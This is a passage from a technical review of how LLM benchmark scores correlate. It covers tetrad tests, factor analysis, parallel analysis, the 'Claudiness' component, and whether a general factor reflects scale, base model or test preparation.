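The passing example uses four loadings from *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*: 0.943 for GPQA Diamond, 0.926 for LiveCodeBench, 0.870 for the competition maths test AIME 2025, and 0.768 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The middle column below uses the correlations these loadings imply, so it passes by construction. In the failing example, which is hypothetical, benchmarks 1 and 2 test coding and benchmarks 3 and 4 test maths. Benchmarks of the same kind correlate at 0.85, and benchmarks of different kinds at 0.60.

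| Product | One factor | Coding and maths factors |
|---|---|---|
| r12 × r34 | 0.873 × 0.668 = 0.58 | 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.72 |
| r13 × r24 | 0.820 × 0.711 = 0.58 | 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36 |
| r14 × r23 | 0.724 × 0.806 = 0.58 | 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36 |

All the correlations in the last column are high and positive, but no single factor can produce them. Dividing the smaller product by the larger gives the square of the correlation between the two factors, which is 0.71 here.

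If one set of four benchmarks passes, that is only weak evidence for a single factor. Three coding benchmarks and one maths benchmark would also pass, because each product would contain exactly one correlation between coding and maths. The condition detects a second factor only if the set includes two benchmarks for each factor.

Krakauer's data fail the test. After he removed the linear effect of release date, GSM8K and HumanEval correlated at 0.90, MATH and GPQA Diamond at 0.86, and GSM8K and GPQA Diamond at 0.47. The first two correlations multiply to 0.77. That product should equal 0.47 times the correlation between HumanEval and MATH, which cannot exceed 0.47. His reported averages imply that the missing correlation is about 0.6, so the products differ by about 0.5, or roughly three standard errors with 19 models.

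But the test assumes that scores rise linearly with the factor, and real scores flatten out near 0 and 100. Suppose a single ability fully determines the scores of five models. They score 40, 80, 95, 97 and 98 on each of two easy benchmarks, and 5, 10, 20, 50 and 80 on each of two hard ones. The two easy benchmarks correlate perfectly, as do the two hard ones, but an easy and a hard one correlate at only 0.66. The products are 1 and 0.44, so the condition fails even though every benchmark ranks the models identically. GSM8K and HumanEval are easier than MATH and GPQA Diamond, so the failure in Krakauer's data could come from this flattening. Repeating the test with logits or rank correlations would help settle whether it does.

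### Extending the test to several factors

FOFC (Find One Factor Clusters), a method from 2016, uses tetrads to sort variables into groups. It finds sets of three benchmarks that pass the tetrad condition whichever fourth benchmark the analyst adds. The benchmarks in such a set depend on one factor, and FOFC merges overlapping sets. Each factor needs at least three benchmarks, and each benchmark may depend on only one factor. Even eight benchmarks contain 70 sets of four, so a few wrong tests can make the grouping wrong.

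Rank-based methods generalise the tetrad condition. They use a table of correlations between two sets of benchmarks, with one set in the rows and a different set in the columns. If a single factor is the only connection between the sets, each row is a multiple of every other row, and the table has rank 1. The tetrad condition is the smallest case, with two rows and two columns. If two factors connect the sets, the rank is at most 2. Showing that two factors are not enough takes at least six benchmarks, three in the rows and three in the columns. In 2022, Huang and colleagues developed a rank-based method that can also find hidden variables that no benchmark measures directly, such as a general factor g that affects coding skill and maths skill, which in turn affect the scores.

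GIN (generalised independent noise), from 2020, combines several benchmarks with weights chosen so that the hidden factor cancels out. It then tests whether the remainder is independent of other benchmarks, not just uncorrelated with them. When the noise is not normally distributed, this can reveal which hidden factor causes which. With normal noise, uncorrelated variables are also independent, so testing for independence adds nothing.

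All three methods build a structure from many separate tests, so early errors can affect later steps. Ng and colleagues developed an alternative, SALAD, which scores each complete structure. The score rewards a match with the correlations and penalises each free parameter. They tested the methods on simulated data and used F1 to measure how well each recovered the links. The table shows the results with 100 samples, about the number of models in a large benchmark table.

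| Method | Each benchmark depends on one factor | Hierarchy of factors |
|---|---|---|
| SALAD | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| FOFC | 0.90, from 8 of 12 runs | every run failed |
| Huang and colleagues' method | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| GIN | 0.35 | 0.48 |

With 10,000 samples, Huang and colleagues' method reached 0.93 and 0.88. GIN's scores hardly changed, even though Ng and colleagues tested it on data with the non-normal noise it needs.

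SALAD's results are impressive for such small samples, but the simulated data met its assumptions exactly. Relations were linear, the noise was normal, and the true structure belonged to the class that SALAD searched. Real benchmarks often require several skills at once, which SALAD's simpler version does not allow. That version also permits at most one hidden factor for every three benchmarks, so it would return a single factor for Krakauer's five benchmarks whatever the scores were.

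### Factor analysis and principal components

Most studies of AI benchmarks use factor analysis, which estimates the loadings and then checks how well they reproduce the correlations. With several factors, each benchmark has a loading on each one. Factor analysis splits a benchmark's variance into its communality, which is the part it shares with other benchmarks through the factors, and a specific part. Humanity's Last Exam has a loading of 0.768 on a single factor, so its communality is 0.768², or 59%, and the other 41% of its variance is specific to it.

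In exploratory factor analysis, the analyst chooses the number of factors and estimates every loading from the data. Confirmatory factor analysis requires the analyst to specify the structure in advance, for example that coding benchmarks have no loading on a maths factor. If the correlations predicted under that structure differ too much from the observed ones, this is evidence against it.

Principal component analysis (PCA) makes no distinction between shared and specific variance. Its first component, PC1, therefore includes some of the noise in each benchmark. If k benchmarks all correlate at r, then

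PC1's share of the total variance = r + (1 − r)/k.

A factor's share of the total variance is r, so with five benchmarks that correlate at 0.5, the factor takes 50%, while PC1 takes 60%. Some studies instead report the factor's share of the common variance, here 100%. A study can therefore describe the same data as 50%, 60% or 100% general. Zhu preferred factor analysis because PCA mixes noise with shared capability. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) made the same choice in *From Benchmarks to Skills* and added that one erratic benchmark can dominate a principal component.

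Factor analysis is also ambiguous, because analysts can rotate the factors without changing the fit. In the earlier coding and maths example, one factor accounts for 72.5% of the total variance before rotation, and a second, which contrasts coding with maths, accounts for 12.5%. Varimax, a common rotation, keeps the factors uncorrelated and favours loadings that are either large or small. It replaces the original factors with a coding factor and a maths factor that account for 42.5% each. The general factor no longer appears in the output, although the correlations are the same. Zhu warns that varimax hides a strong general factor in this way. An oblique rotation, which lets the factors correlate, would show that coding and maths are closely related.

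### How many factors to keep

Kaiser's rule of keeping every factor with an eigenvalue above 1 is easy to apply but often keeps too many. Parallel analysis, which John Horn introduced in 1965, compares the eigenvalues with those from random data of the same size. One way to create such data is to shuffle each benchmark's scores among the models, repeating this thousands of times to produce thousands of tables. The analyst keeps the first factor if its eigenvalue is larger than the first eigenvalue in 95% of the shuffled tables, then does the same for the second, and stops at the first factor that fails.

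The two rules can disagree. With six benchmarks and only nine models, Krakauer found a second eigenvalue of 1.49. Kaiser's rule would keep that factor, but parallel analysis would reject it because its threshold was 1.92. The difference between the two thresholds is larger for tables with many benchmarks and few models. Maimon and colleagues tested 60 models on 44 tasks and found eight factors, using Kaiser's rule and a requirement that the factors explain 85% of the variance. A table of random numbers that size would have well over a dozen eigenvalues above 1, the largest around 3.4. Maimon and colleagues describe the choice of eight as a balance between statistical support and interpretability, not as the only correct number.

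Parallel analysis has the opposite weakness when the first factor is very large. It can miss a real second factor because little variance is left for it. Krakauer's five benchmarks had a first eigenvalue of 4.50 out of a total of 5, which left 0.50 for the other four components together. The second eigenvalue had to exceed 1.48 to count as significant, which was impossible even if a second factor was real. His conclusion that only PC1 is significant therefore doesn't show whether a second factor exists.

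In the coding and maths example, the eigenvalues are 3.05, 0.65, 0.15 and 0.15, so both rules would keep one factor, although the data come from two. A better test compares the second eigenvalue with second eigenvalues from data simulated under a one-factor model. If one factor with equal loadings produced the same average correlation, the last three eigenvalues would each be about 0.32, so 0.65 would stand out in a large sample.

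Parallel analysis keeps one factor in Zhu's 12 benchmarks, because the first eigenvalue (9.53) is far above its threshold of 1.79 and the second (0.91) is below its threshold of 1.57. But the 11 eigenvalues after the first average only 0.22. If the benchmarks' specific parts were equal, chance would raise the largest of these to about 0.4 with 96 independent cases. The second eigenvalue is more than twice that, which suggests either a smaller second factor or one benchmark with an unusually large specific part.

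### What the studies found

The first large analyses reached different conclusions. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) examined 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a broad collection of language tests. The mean correlation between tasks was 0.56. They chose three factors using the Hull method, which balances fit against simplicity, and interpreted them as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next piece of text) and reasoning. Together the three factors explained 82% of the variance.

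Their factor model fitted poorly, with a comparative fit index of 0.70, where 1 is a perfect fit and analysts usually want at least 0.90. They expected this with so few AI models. A Bayesian analysis produced a similar grouping of tasks.

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) sorted 12 benchmarks into four broad abilities and applied confirmatory factor analysis to the scores of 591 models. They found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variance.

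More recent studies also find one large factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* covers 156 models and 10 benchmarks. Parallel analysis indicated one factor, which explained 75% of the total variance. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports that one factor explains almost 70% of the variance in WILD, a dataset of model responses. However, up to three components passed parallel analysis.

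Epoch AI calculated rank correlations instead of factors. Across 17 benchmarks (15 in its description of the method), the median correlation was 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as maths or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A single factor would not explain this difference unless loadings were higher in some categories. Applying the tetrad calculation to the two medians gives a correlation of about 0.86 between category factors. This estimate is rough because some pairs of benchmarks had as few as five models in common, but it is more consistent with closely related skills than with interchangeable benchmarks.

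| Study | Models | Benchmarks or tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | three correlated factors, 82% of variance together |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | general factor, about 66% |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | eight factors |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | one factor, 75% |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | one factor kept, PC1 79% |
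| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | one component kept, PC1 90% |

### Why the results differ

Factor analysis finds dimensions along which the tested models differ. The ADeLe Team, which promotes expert-written ability scales as an alternative to factor analysis, points out that an ability that nearly all models have, or nearly all lack, cannot appear as a factor. The team attributes the conflicting results to changing populations of models and narrow sets of benchmarks.

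The language modelling factor in Burnell and colleagues' study supports this explanation. Four of their tasks measured language modelling directly, for example by scoring how well a model predicted the next words of a text. Eight of their 29 models had undergone instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, and these tended to score lower on the language modelling factor (a correlation of −0.50) and higher on the reasoning factor (0.44). A study that tests only instruction-tuned models on questions and problems would be unlikely to find this division between language modelling and reasoning. Maimon and colleagues used only instruction-tuned models, and the 10 benchmarks in the analysis of 156 models include no direct test of next-word prediction.

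Finding three factors also does not rule out a general one. Burnell and colleagues' factors correlated at 0.43, 0.51 and 0.22. A general factor underlying all three would reproduce these correlations exactly, with loadings of about 1.0 for comprehension, 0.43 for language modelling and 0.51 for reasoning. This fit is not evidence for a general factor, because three loadings can match most sets of three positive correlations. With 29 models, the correlations are also uncertain, and the 95% interval for the lowest runs from −0.14 to 0.53.

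The number of factors found also depends on how many benchmarks test each skill. If a table has only one test of a skill, factor analysis treats that skill as part of the test's specific variance. Adding two similar tests can make the skill appear as a separate factor, even though the models haven't changed. This is one reason studies with 27 or 44 tasks find more factors than studies with five or ten benchmarks.

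Benchmark designers may also leave out abilities that would weaken the general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* tested ten models on Raven's matrices, which are visual pattern-completion puzzles. Scores on the image version correlated at only 0.09 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks. With only ten models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.57 to 0.68, so the true correlation could be high. The paper's combined score, which also covers working memory and flexible rule-switching, correlated with the same average at 0.86.

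Models can have uneven abilities even if a factor analysis finds only one to three factors, because the number of factors is not the number of abilities. A model can be much better at coding than at visual puzzles, and if every other model has the same weakness, it will not show up in the correlations. The ADeLe Team, by contrast, considers it inconsistent to say both that models have only one to three capabilities and that their abilities are uneven.

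### Residual correlations after removing PC1

To look for smaller factors, Krakauer removed PC1 from his five benchmarks and correlated what was left. The ten residual correlations averaged −0.24, and seven were negative. He argues that if one factor explained everything, the residual correlations would be near zero, with random signs. He interprets the negative ones as trade-offs between skills, but removing PC1 produces negative correlations even when models face no trade-offs.

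Suppose that k standardised benchmarks all correlate equally. PC1 is then proportional to each model's average score, and removing it leaves the difference between each score and that average. For any model, these differences add up to zero. If a model is above its own average on one benchmark, it must be below it on others. Because the sum is zero for every model, its variance is also zero. Write v for the variance of each residual and c for the covariance of each pair. Then

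k × v + k × (k − 1) × c = 0,

so the correlation between any two residuals is c/v = −1/(k − 1).

With five benchmarks, the expected average is −0.25, almost exactly the mean that Krakauer found. His benchmarks do not all correlate equally, but their weights on PC1 are all between 0.44 and 0.46, so the result is a close approximation. In his analysis of four benchmarks, the expected average is −0.33. Most pairs would be negative in any period, but he treats four pairs that stayed negative in two successive periods as evidence of a lasting trade-off.

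The mean therefore provides no evidence of trade-offs, and neither do pairs close to it. MMLU and HumanEval, for example, had a residual correlation of −0.40, which is well within chance variation around −0.25 for 19 models. Krakauer describes this pair as a trade-off between knowledge and code. Three pairs are much further from the expected value:

| Pair | After removing PC1 | After removing only the date trend |
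|---|---|---|
| MATH and GPQA Diamond | +0.59 | 0.86 |
| GSM8K and HumanEval | +0.53 | 0.90 |
| GSM8K and GPQA Diamond | −0.80 | 0.47 |

Each value in the middle column is more than three standard errors from −0.25. Specific parts of different sizes would change the expected values, but could not alone produce two pairs that are positively correlated within themselves and so negatively correlated with each other. The last column, which does not depend on PC1, has the same pattern. In these 19 models, MATH and GPQA Diamond share something that GSM8K and HumanEval lack, or the reverse.

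Krakauer calls the two groups reasoning and execution. They could equally be hard and easy benchmarks, since curved relations between the scores and a single ability would produce the same pattern. The pairing is also unstable over time. The residual correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond fell from +0.92 in one period to +0.13 in the next, with only seven models in each period.

There are safer ways to look for a second factor. An analyst can fit a one-factor model and subtract the correlations it predicts from the observed ones. These differences should average close to zero if one factor is enough, so a group of large positive differences would suggest a second factor. The analyst can also estimate general capability from benchmarks outside the pair under study, so that the pair's own scores don't affect the estimate.

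### The second component in Epoch AI's data

Epoch AI found a second component in a broader set of benchmarks and nicknamed it "Claudiness", after Anthropic's Claude models. Its PCA used the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, limited to benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component captured about half the variance, and all its listed weights were positive. In a parallel analysis, the second component was borderline and the rest looked like noise.

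The second component has large positive weights on benchmarks of agentic work, where a model carries out a task over many steps. These include The Agent Company (0.42), which simulates office work, and OSWorld (0.35), which tests computer use. The component's largest negative weights are on the visual benchmarks VideoMME (−0.35) and VPCT (−0.28) and on the hardest tier of FrontierMath (−0.26), a set of advanced maths problems. The five models with the highest values on this component are all Claude models, from Sonnet 3.5 to Opus 4, and the five with the lowest are all from OpenAI, including GPT-5 and GPT-4o.

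The second component compares models after taking their general level into account, so Claude models may still be good at maths and vision despite the negative weights. A model that does well on maths can have a high value if it does even better on agentic tasks. Some weights must be negative because PCA makes the second component uncorrelated with the first, whose weights are all positive. The sign of a component is also arbitrary, and reversing it would put the OpenAI models at the top, so the component could then be called "GPT-ness".

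One developer's models occupy the top five places on the component and another's occupy the bottom five, so the component is unlikely to be noise. But models from one developer often share training data and methods, so the five Claude models are far from independent evidence. Epoch AI also filled in missing scores by averaging the scores of the five most similar models. If those models usually come from the same developer, this would make each developer's models look more alike than they are. Repeating the analysis with only measured scores, and then leaving out each developer in turn, would show how much the component depends on the filled-in scores and on any one developer.

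## Telling general capability apart from scale, base model and test preparation

A factor analysis can show that one factor explains most of the variation in benchmark scores, but not what that factor is. The factor could be an ability that all the tasks need, or it could reflect something researchers can measure or control, such as a model's size, the base model it was built on, or how much it was trained on similar tasks. If it reflects one of these variables, it should shrink or disappear when researchers hold that variable fixed.

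As with release date, holding one of these variables fixed may remove part of g itself. If the factor remains after the adjustment, the variable doesn't fully explain it, but if the factor shrinks, the variable could be either an alternative explanation to g or one of g's causes.

### Scale

Kearns examined the effect of parameter count, the number of adjustable values in a model. He used 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and their scores on 19 subtasks of BBH, which range from counting objects to detecting sarcasm. For each subtask he fitted an S-shaped curve:

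expected score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp[−α × (log n − β)])

Here n is the parameter count and c is the score from random guessing. β is the log size at which a model gets halfway from guessing to a perfect score, and α is the steepness of the curve.

He then correlated the parts of the scores that the curves left unexplained. The mean rank correlation between subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the first eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34, or from 62% to 49% of the total variance. Size therefore accounts for some, but not most, of what the subtasks share.

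The individual curves also suggest that size doesn't fully explain the correlations between subtasks. If size were the only thing two subtasks had in common, their correlation would be about √(R_a × R_b), where R_a and R_b are the shares of variance that size explains in each. The highest share for any subtask was 0.52, so no pair would correlate above about 0.52, but the average pair correlates at 0.64.

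Model size also explains only part of the main factor. In Kearns's analysis of the raw scores, the largest factor accounted for 72% of the variance the subtasks shared, and size explained 47% of the differences between models on that factor. He cites earlier estimates of about 49% for the comprehension factor that Burnell and colleagues found and 25% for Ilić and Gignac's general factor.

Kearns nonetheless concludes that the general factor is best explained as a proxy for scale. His main evidence is a "structured capabilities" model with two layers:

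capability_j = w_j × log n + a residual part

transformed score_b = the sum of loading_bj × capability_j + specific part_b

Here w_j is the effect of size on capability j. The transformation is a logit that allows for guessing, based on ln[(score − c)/(1 − score)]. Kearns used five capabilities, the number that parallel analysis suggested for the raw scores. The table compares the model with one that omits size but uses the same transformed scores.

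| Measure | Without size | With size |
|---|---|---|
| CFI (higher is better) | 0.984 | 0.978 |
| RMSEA (lower is better) | 0.062 | 0.068 |
| SRMR (lower is better) | 0.011 | 0.014 |
| AIC (lower is better) | 222,038 | 218,743 |
| BIC (lower is better) | 222,703 | 219,439 |
| Three largest factors, share of common variance | 41%, 37%, 14% | 41%, 36%, 14% |

Including model size slightly worsens CFI, RMSEA and SRMR, which measure how closely the statistical model reproduces the observed correlations. It improves AIC and BIC, which weigh the likelihood of the data against the number of parameters, because size helps to predict scores. The first three measures get worse because the statistical model allows size to affect the 19 subtasks only through the five capabilities. If that restriction held, the chi-squared misfit statistic should rise by about 14, but it rises by 580, from 1,547 to 2,127.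 Size seems to affect some subtasks by other routes as well, although with thousands of AI models even small departures from the restriction produce a large chi-squared.

The last row of the table undermines the claim that size explains the dominant factor. That factor accounted for 72% of the common variance in the raw scores, but it had already split in two in the version without size. Transforming the scores split it, and adding size then changed almost nothing. The factors in both versions can also correlate with one another, so a general factor could still underlie them. Kearns warns that his model is purely observational and gives no basis for causal claims.

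In a second experiment, Kearns left out one subtask at a time and predicted how the top-scoring 20% of models would do on it. The mean squared error was 3.56 when he used size alone and 1.16 when he used capabilities estimated from the other subtasks. This result is also hard to reconcile with a pure size effect, because the other scores must contain a good deal of information that parameter count lacks.

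But parameter count is an imperfect measure of scale. Pretraining compute, the amount of calculation used to train the base model, is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens (the pieces of text the model learns from). According to Jin and colleagues, Google trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on 2 trillion tokens and the 9-billion-parameter one on 8 trillion, so the larger model has 4.5 times the parameters but used about 18 times the compute. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, found that Llama 3 8B closely matches Llama 2 70B, a much larger model that took a similar amount of compute. Adjusting for parameter count therefore doesn't fully remove the effect of compute, and part of the remaining correlation of 0.48 may still come from scale.

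### Base model

An analyst can control for scale more completely by comparing only models fine-tuned from the same base model, since these share their architecture, parameter count and pretraining data. Without this restriction, the base model is a common cause, because a strong base tends to raise every score of every model derived from it. Shared base models also make the entries on a leaderboard far from independent. Jin and colleagues identified the base model of 3,360 of the 4,576 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, and 332 of those came from Qwen2.5-14B.

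They ran a separate principal component analysis on the descendants of each of eight common base models. For five of the base models, the first three components covered almost the same directions, with a distance of at most 0.03 on a scale where 0 means identical. Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B were between 0.23 and 0.36 away from those five. How benchmarks correlate therefore depends partly on the base model, and a single analysis of the whole leaderboard mixes several correlation patterns.

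Jin and colleagues developed Hierarchical Component Analysis (HCA) to look for causal relations among the hidden capabilities. HCA assumes that a few capabilities determine the scores in the same way for every base model. It also assumes that these capabilities affect one another in a fixed order, though the strength of the effects can differ between base models. Each capability also has its own source, which is variation that doesn't come from the other capabilities.

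1. For each base, it applies independent component analysis (ICA) to the scores of the fine-tuned models. ICA looks for weighted sums of scores that are fully independent of one another, not just uncorrelated. These sums are estimates of the three sources. The step works only if the sources are not normally distributed.
2. It compares the weights of the first source across bases. No other capability affects the first one, so its source is simply the capability itself on a different scale. The weights should therefore be proportional in every base.
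3. It removes the first capability's direction from the weights of the second source. What remains should again be proportional across bases, and it identifies the second capability. HCA then does the same for the third.
4. ICA returns the sources in no particular order, so HCA tries every order for every base. With three sources and four bases there are 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations. For each one it estimates the effects between capabilities, and it keeps the combination with the lowest inexactness.

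Inexactness measures how much the recovered sources overlap, and it is 0 if the causal model fits perfectly. Jin and colleagues obtained 0.04 for Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. This means that in the worst of the four, about 4% of the variance in each recovered source comes from the other sources, on average. They had excluded Qwen2-7B, even though its principal components matched those of the other four. Since they picked the subset that fitted best, 0.04 is probably lower than the inexactness they would have found with base models chosen in advance.

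In the resulting three-node graph, general problem-solving affects instruction following, which affects mathematics. A direct arrow also runs from general problem-solving to mathematics, with a weight close to zero in the Llama models and slightly negative in the Qwen models. HCA assumes a hierarchy with an arrow between every pair of capabilities, and uses the data to determine the order and the weights.

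The names of the nodes are also open to doubt. HCA can recover each capability only mixed with the ones before it, so Jin and colleagues chose the mixture that best matched a single benchmark. The "instruction following" factor has a weight of 0.93 on IFEval but also 0.77 on MATH, and the mathematics factor is almost identical to the MATH score. The arrow between the two factors therefore partly reflects their shared dependence on MATH.

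Some shared variation remains among models built on the same base. The published weights imply that the first capability accounts for 14% to 38% of the variance in the second, depending on the base. Size and pretraining cannot explain this, because models with the same base share both. A general ability could explain it, but so could the quality of the fine-tuning, if developers who prepare good data for one skill tend to do so for others.

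The experiment described earlier, in which Jin and colleagues fine-tuned four base models on IFEval, directly tests the arrow from instruction following to mathematics. We can calculate the effect on mathematics that the graph implies by converting the observed score changes into a change in the instruction-following factor, then multiplying that change by the arrow's weight.

| Base model | Arrow's weight | Change in IFEval | Change in MATH implied by the graph | Actual change in MATH |
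|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.27 | +38 | about +9 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.59 | +17 | about +11 | +5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.54 | +19 | about +11 | +3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | not in the graph | +47 | – | −1 |

The two Qwen models' scores moved in the right direction, but by less than half the implied amount. Llama-3-8B's score did not change, perhaps because a model that solves only 5% of the problems has little to gain from following instructions better.

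The intervention was also imperfect. IFEval has no reference answers, so Jin and colleagues trained models on GPT-4's responses to its prompts. Part of the gain on IFEval may come from familiarity with that test, which would not help with mathematics. The experiment therefore does not establish a general causal hierarchy.

The arrows out of general problem-solving remain untested because when Jin and colleagues fine-tuned on BBH, the benchmark closest to that node, even the BBH score barely improved. They suggest that this capability depends mainly on pretraining compute and is hard to raise by fine-tuning.

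### Test preparation

Two models with the same pretraining compute can still differ in how well their training prepared them for a particular kind of test. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this preparation "training on the test task". It differs from contamination, in which the test questions themselves get into the training data. Developers may add question-and-answer data to pretraining, as Qwen's did, or choose the mixture of training text that gives the best benchmark results, as Gemma's and Llama 3's did. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) takes a more direct approach, ranking pretraining documents by their similarity to benchmark examples.

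Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, split into those trained before and after November 2023. Around that date, developers' technical reports began to mention such practices. They fitted the equation

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c_e) + θ × N + r + noise,

where C is pretraining compute, c_e is the point at which scores begin to rise above chance, r is the accuracy of random guessing, and N is 1 for the newer models and 0 for the older ones. The coefficient θ is then the advantage of newer models at equal compute.

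They next fine-tuned every model on the same task-related data and refitted the equation. For multiple-choice tests they used about 100,000 questions from other benchmarks, and for mathematics about 600,000 worked problems.

| Benchmark | Gap between newer and older models | Gap after equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
| GSM8K | 19.1 points | 0.5 points |
| ARC Challenge, as multiple choice | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
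| HellaSwag, as multiple choice | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |

None of the remaining gaps was statistically significant. Older models gained much more from the fine-tuning than newer ones, which would make sense if the newer ones had already received similar training.

That explanation holds only if fine-tuning evens out preparation without hiding real differences in ability. To check this, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recreated the gap using only older models. They gave some task training to copies of the larger ones, those with at least as much pretraining compute as the smallest newer model. The trained copies led the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. After they fine-tuned both groups further, the lead fell to 0.6 points on each benchmark. The adjustment can therefore remove an advantage known to come from preparation alone.

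The newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions but did not necessarily know more, as the rows for ARC Challenge (school science questions) and HellaSwag (common sense) show. In the usual version of both tests, the evaluator checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question, without showing it the options together. Newer and older models did about equally well in this format. A gap of more than 11 points appeared only when the evaluators listed the options and asked for a letter. MMLU normally lists the options, and its gap almost disappeared when the list was removed.

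Skill at answering multiple-choice questions is a hidden common cause of scores on MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag, and it has little to do with their subject matter. If differences in test preparation produced most of the correlation among benchmark scores, preparing every model equally should weaken the shared factor.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tried this in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* and found the opposite. They fine-tuned each of 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models, and compared the scores before and after.

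| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| PC1's share of variance, all models | 70% | 86% |
| PC1's share of variance, Qwen models only | 74% | 93% |
| Average agreement between two benchmarks' rankings (Kendall's τ) | 0.52 | 0.76 |

Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two benchmarks rank the models identically and 0 if the rankings are unrelated, rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Developers apparently prepare their models more for some tests than for others, which hides part of what the scores have in common. Differences between subject areas also shrank, although mathematics stayed somewhat distinct. τ was 0.84 between the two mathematics benchmarks and 0.66 to 0.77 between those and benchmarks in other areas.

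Independent evidence suggests that the fine-tuning did not create this agreement. Zhang and colleagues measured how well the original base models predicted new text from Wikipedia, StackExchange and scientific preprints, all written in 2025, after every model in the study had been released. The models' ranking on this task, which involves no benchmark questions, had an average agreement of 0.78 with their rankings after fine-tuning. For models that were already instruction-tuned, the agreement was only 0.51.

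The factor that remains after equal preparation tracks pretraining compute. Among the older models studied by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, a linear fit on log compute explained 63% of the variation in MMLU accuracy before task training and 95% after it. Scale therefore looks like a stronger candidate explanation for this factor than it did in Kearns's data, which had only parameter counts and mostly fine-tuned variants. However, compute varied by a factor of several thousand across the older models, and almost any ability will follow compute closely over such a wide range. The result is much weaker evidence about models with similar compute budgets.

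Part of the increase in agreement may simply come from less noise in the rankings. Small models often score near chance before fine-tuning, so their rankings are mostly noise. Fine-tuning raises their scores above chance and makes the rankings more reliable, which would increase the correlations even if every model had been equally prepared. Zhang and colleagues also excluded six benchmarks for anomalies such as no improvement in more than 20% of the models, which may have removed some of the tests least likely to agree with the rest.

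Fine-tuning models equally may not prepare them equally either. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) examines checkpoints of three open models and links longer pretraining to worse results after fine-tuning. Recent small models have often had unusually long pretraining, so equal fine-tuning could put them at a disadvantage. Results also depend on the fine-tuning data. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small Qwen model on different sets of 1,000 reasoning examples, and its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16%.

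Wang and Heckel propose an adjustment that needs no training set. They first apply reinforcement learning to a single solved example, so that the model learns the expected format. They then train the model on the benchmark's questions without the answers, rewarding each response that matches the one it gives most often. The MATH-500 result varied by less than 1% across different choices of the first example. Models did almost as well on the half of the benchmark held out of training.

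Wang and Heckel used this method to compare Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions that other researchers had fine-tuned for reasoning. The published scores of the fine-tuned versions were 27 points higher on average. After the adjustment, the gap almost vanished, although DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on the outputs of a stronger model, kept a consistent lead. Wang and Heckel infer that many reported gains in reasoning were gains in familiarity with the task. However, their adjustment is itself a form of reinforcement learning on maths problems, so it may have taught the base model some of the same reasoning skills as well as the format.

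None of these adjustments removes the effect of memorised test questions, because a model that has seen the answers can still recall them after fine-tuning. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that most developers publish no figures on the overlap between training and test data, and that outsiders cannot measure it directly. Many commercial models also cannot be adjusted because their providers make fine-tuning difficult, so the evidence on preparation comes mostly from open models.

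### Explanations without a single cause

Even if the shared factor survived every adjustment, it might not be a single ability. Under Thomson's sampling theory, benchmarks that draw on overlapping sets of skills correlate as if one factor drove them all, as in the earlier example with 100 unrelated skills. Krakauer lists two other theories from psychology in which psychometric g is a statistical pattern that no single capacity causes. In process overlap theory, tests correlate because many of them require some of the same mental processes. In mutualism, they correlate because separate skills help one another develop.

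A small example shows how strong the effect of mutualism can be. Suppose a model has five skills, each measured by one benchmark, and that training continues until each skill settles at

skill_i = own part_i + 0.2 × (the sum of the other four skills).

Each skill's own part could be, for example, the amount of good training data for that skill. These parts have equal variance and are unrelated, so no common cause drives all five skills. Solving the five equations gives a correlation of 0.875 between every pair of skills, and PC1 captures 90% of the variance. Krakauer found the same 90% for his five main benchmarks. A one-factor model with loadings of about 0.935 also gives correlations of 0.875, so no analysis of the correlations can tell the two explanations apart, however many AI models are included.

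Krakauer notes that language models' scores could also correlate through shared data instead of a shared mechanism, because developers train the models on overlapping collections of internet text. A model trained on a larger or cleaner copy of the web would have seen more mathematics, code and history, so it could score higher on all three even if it learned each separately. This possibility has no close parallel in human testing.

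### What interventions can separate

These explanations predict different results when someone changes one part of a model. The figures in the table use the two earlier examples, mutualism and the version of Thomson's theory in which each benchmark draws on 81 of 100 skills.

| Explanation | Intervention | Effect on the other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| One factor | Raise g | All rise in proportion to their loadings |
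| One factor | Raise one benchmark's specific part by 1 point | None |
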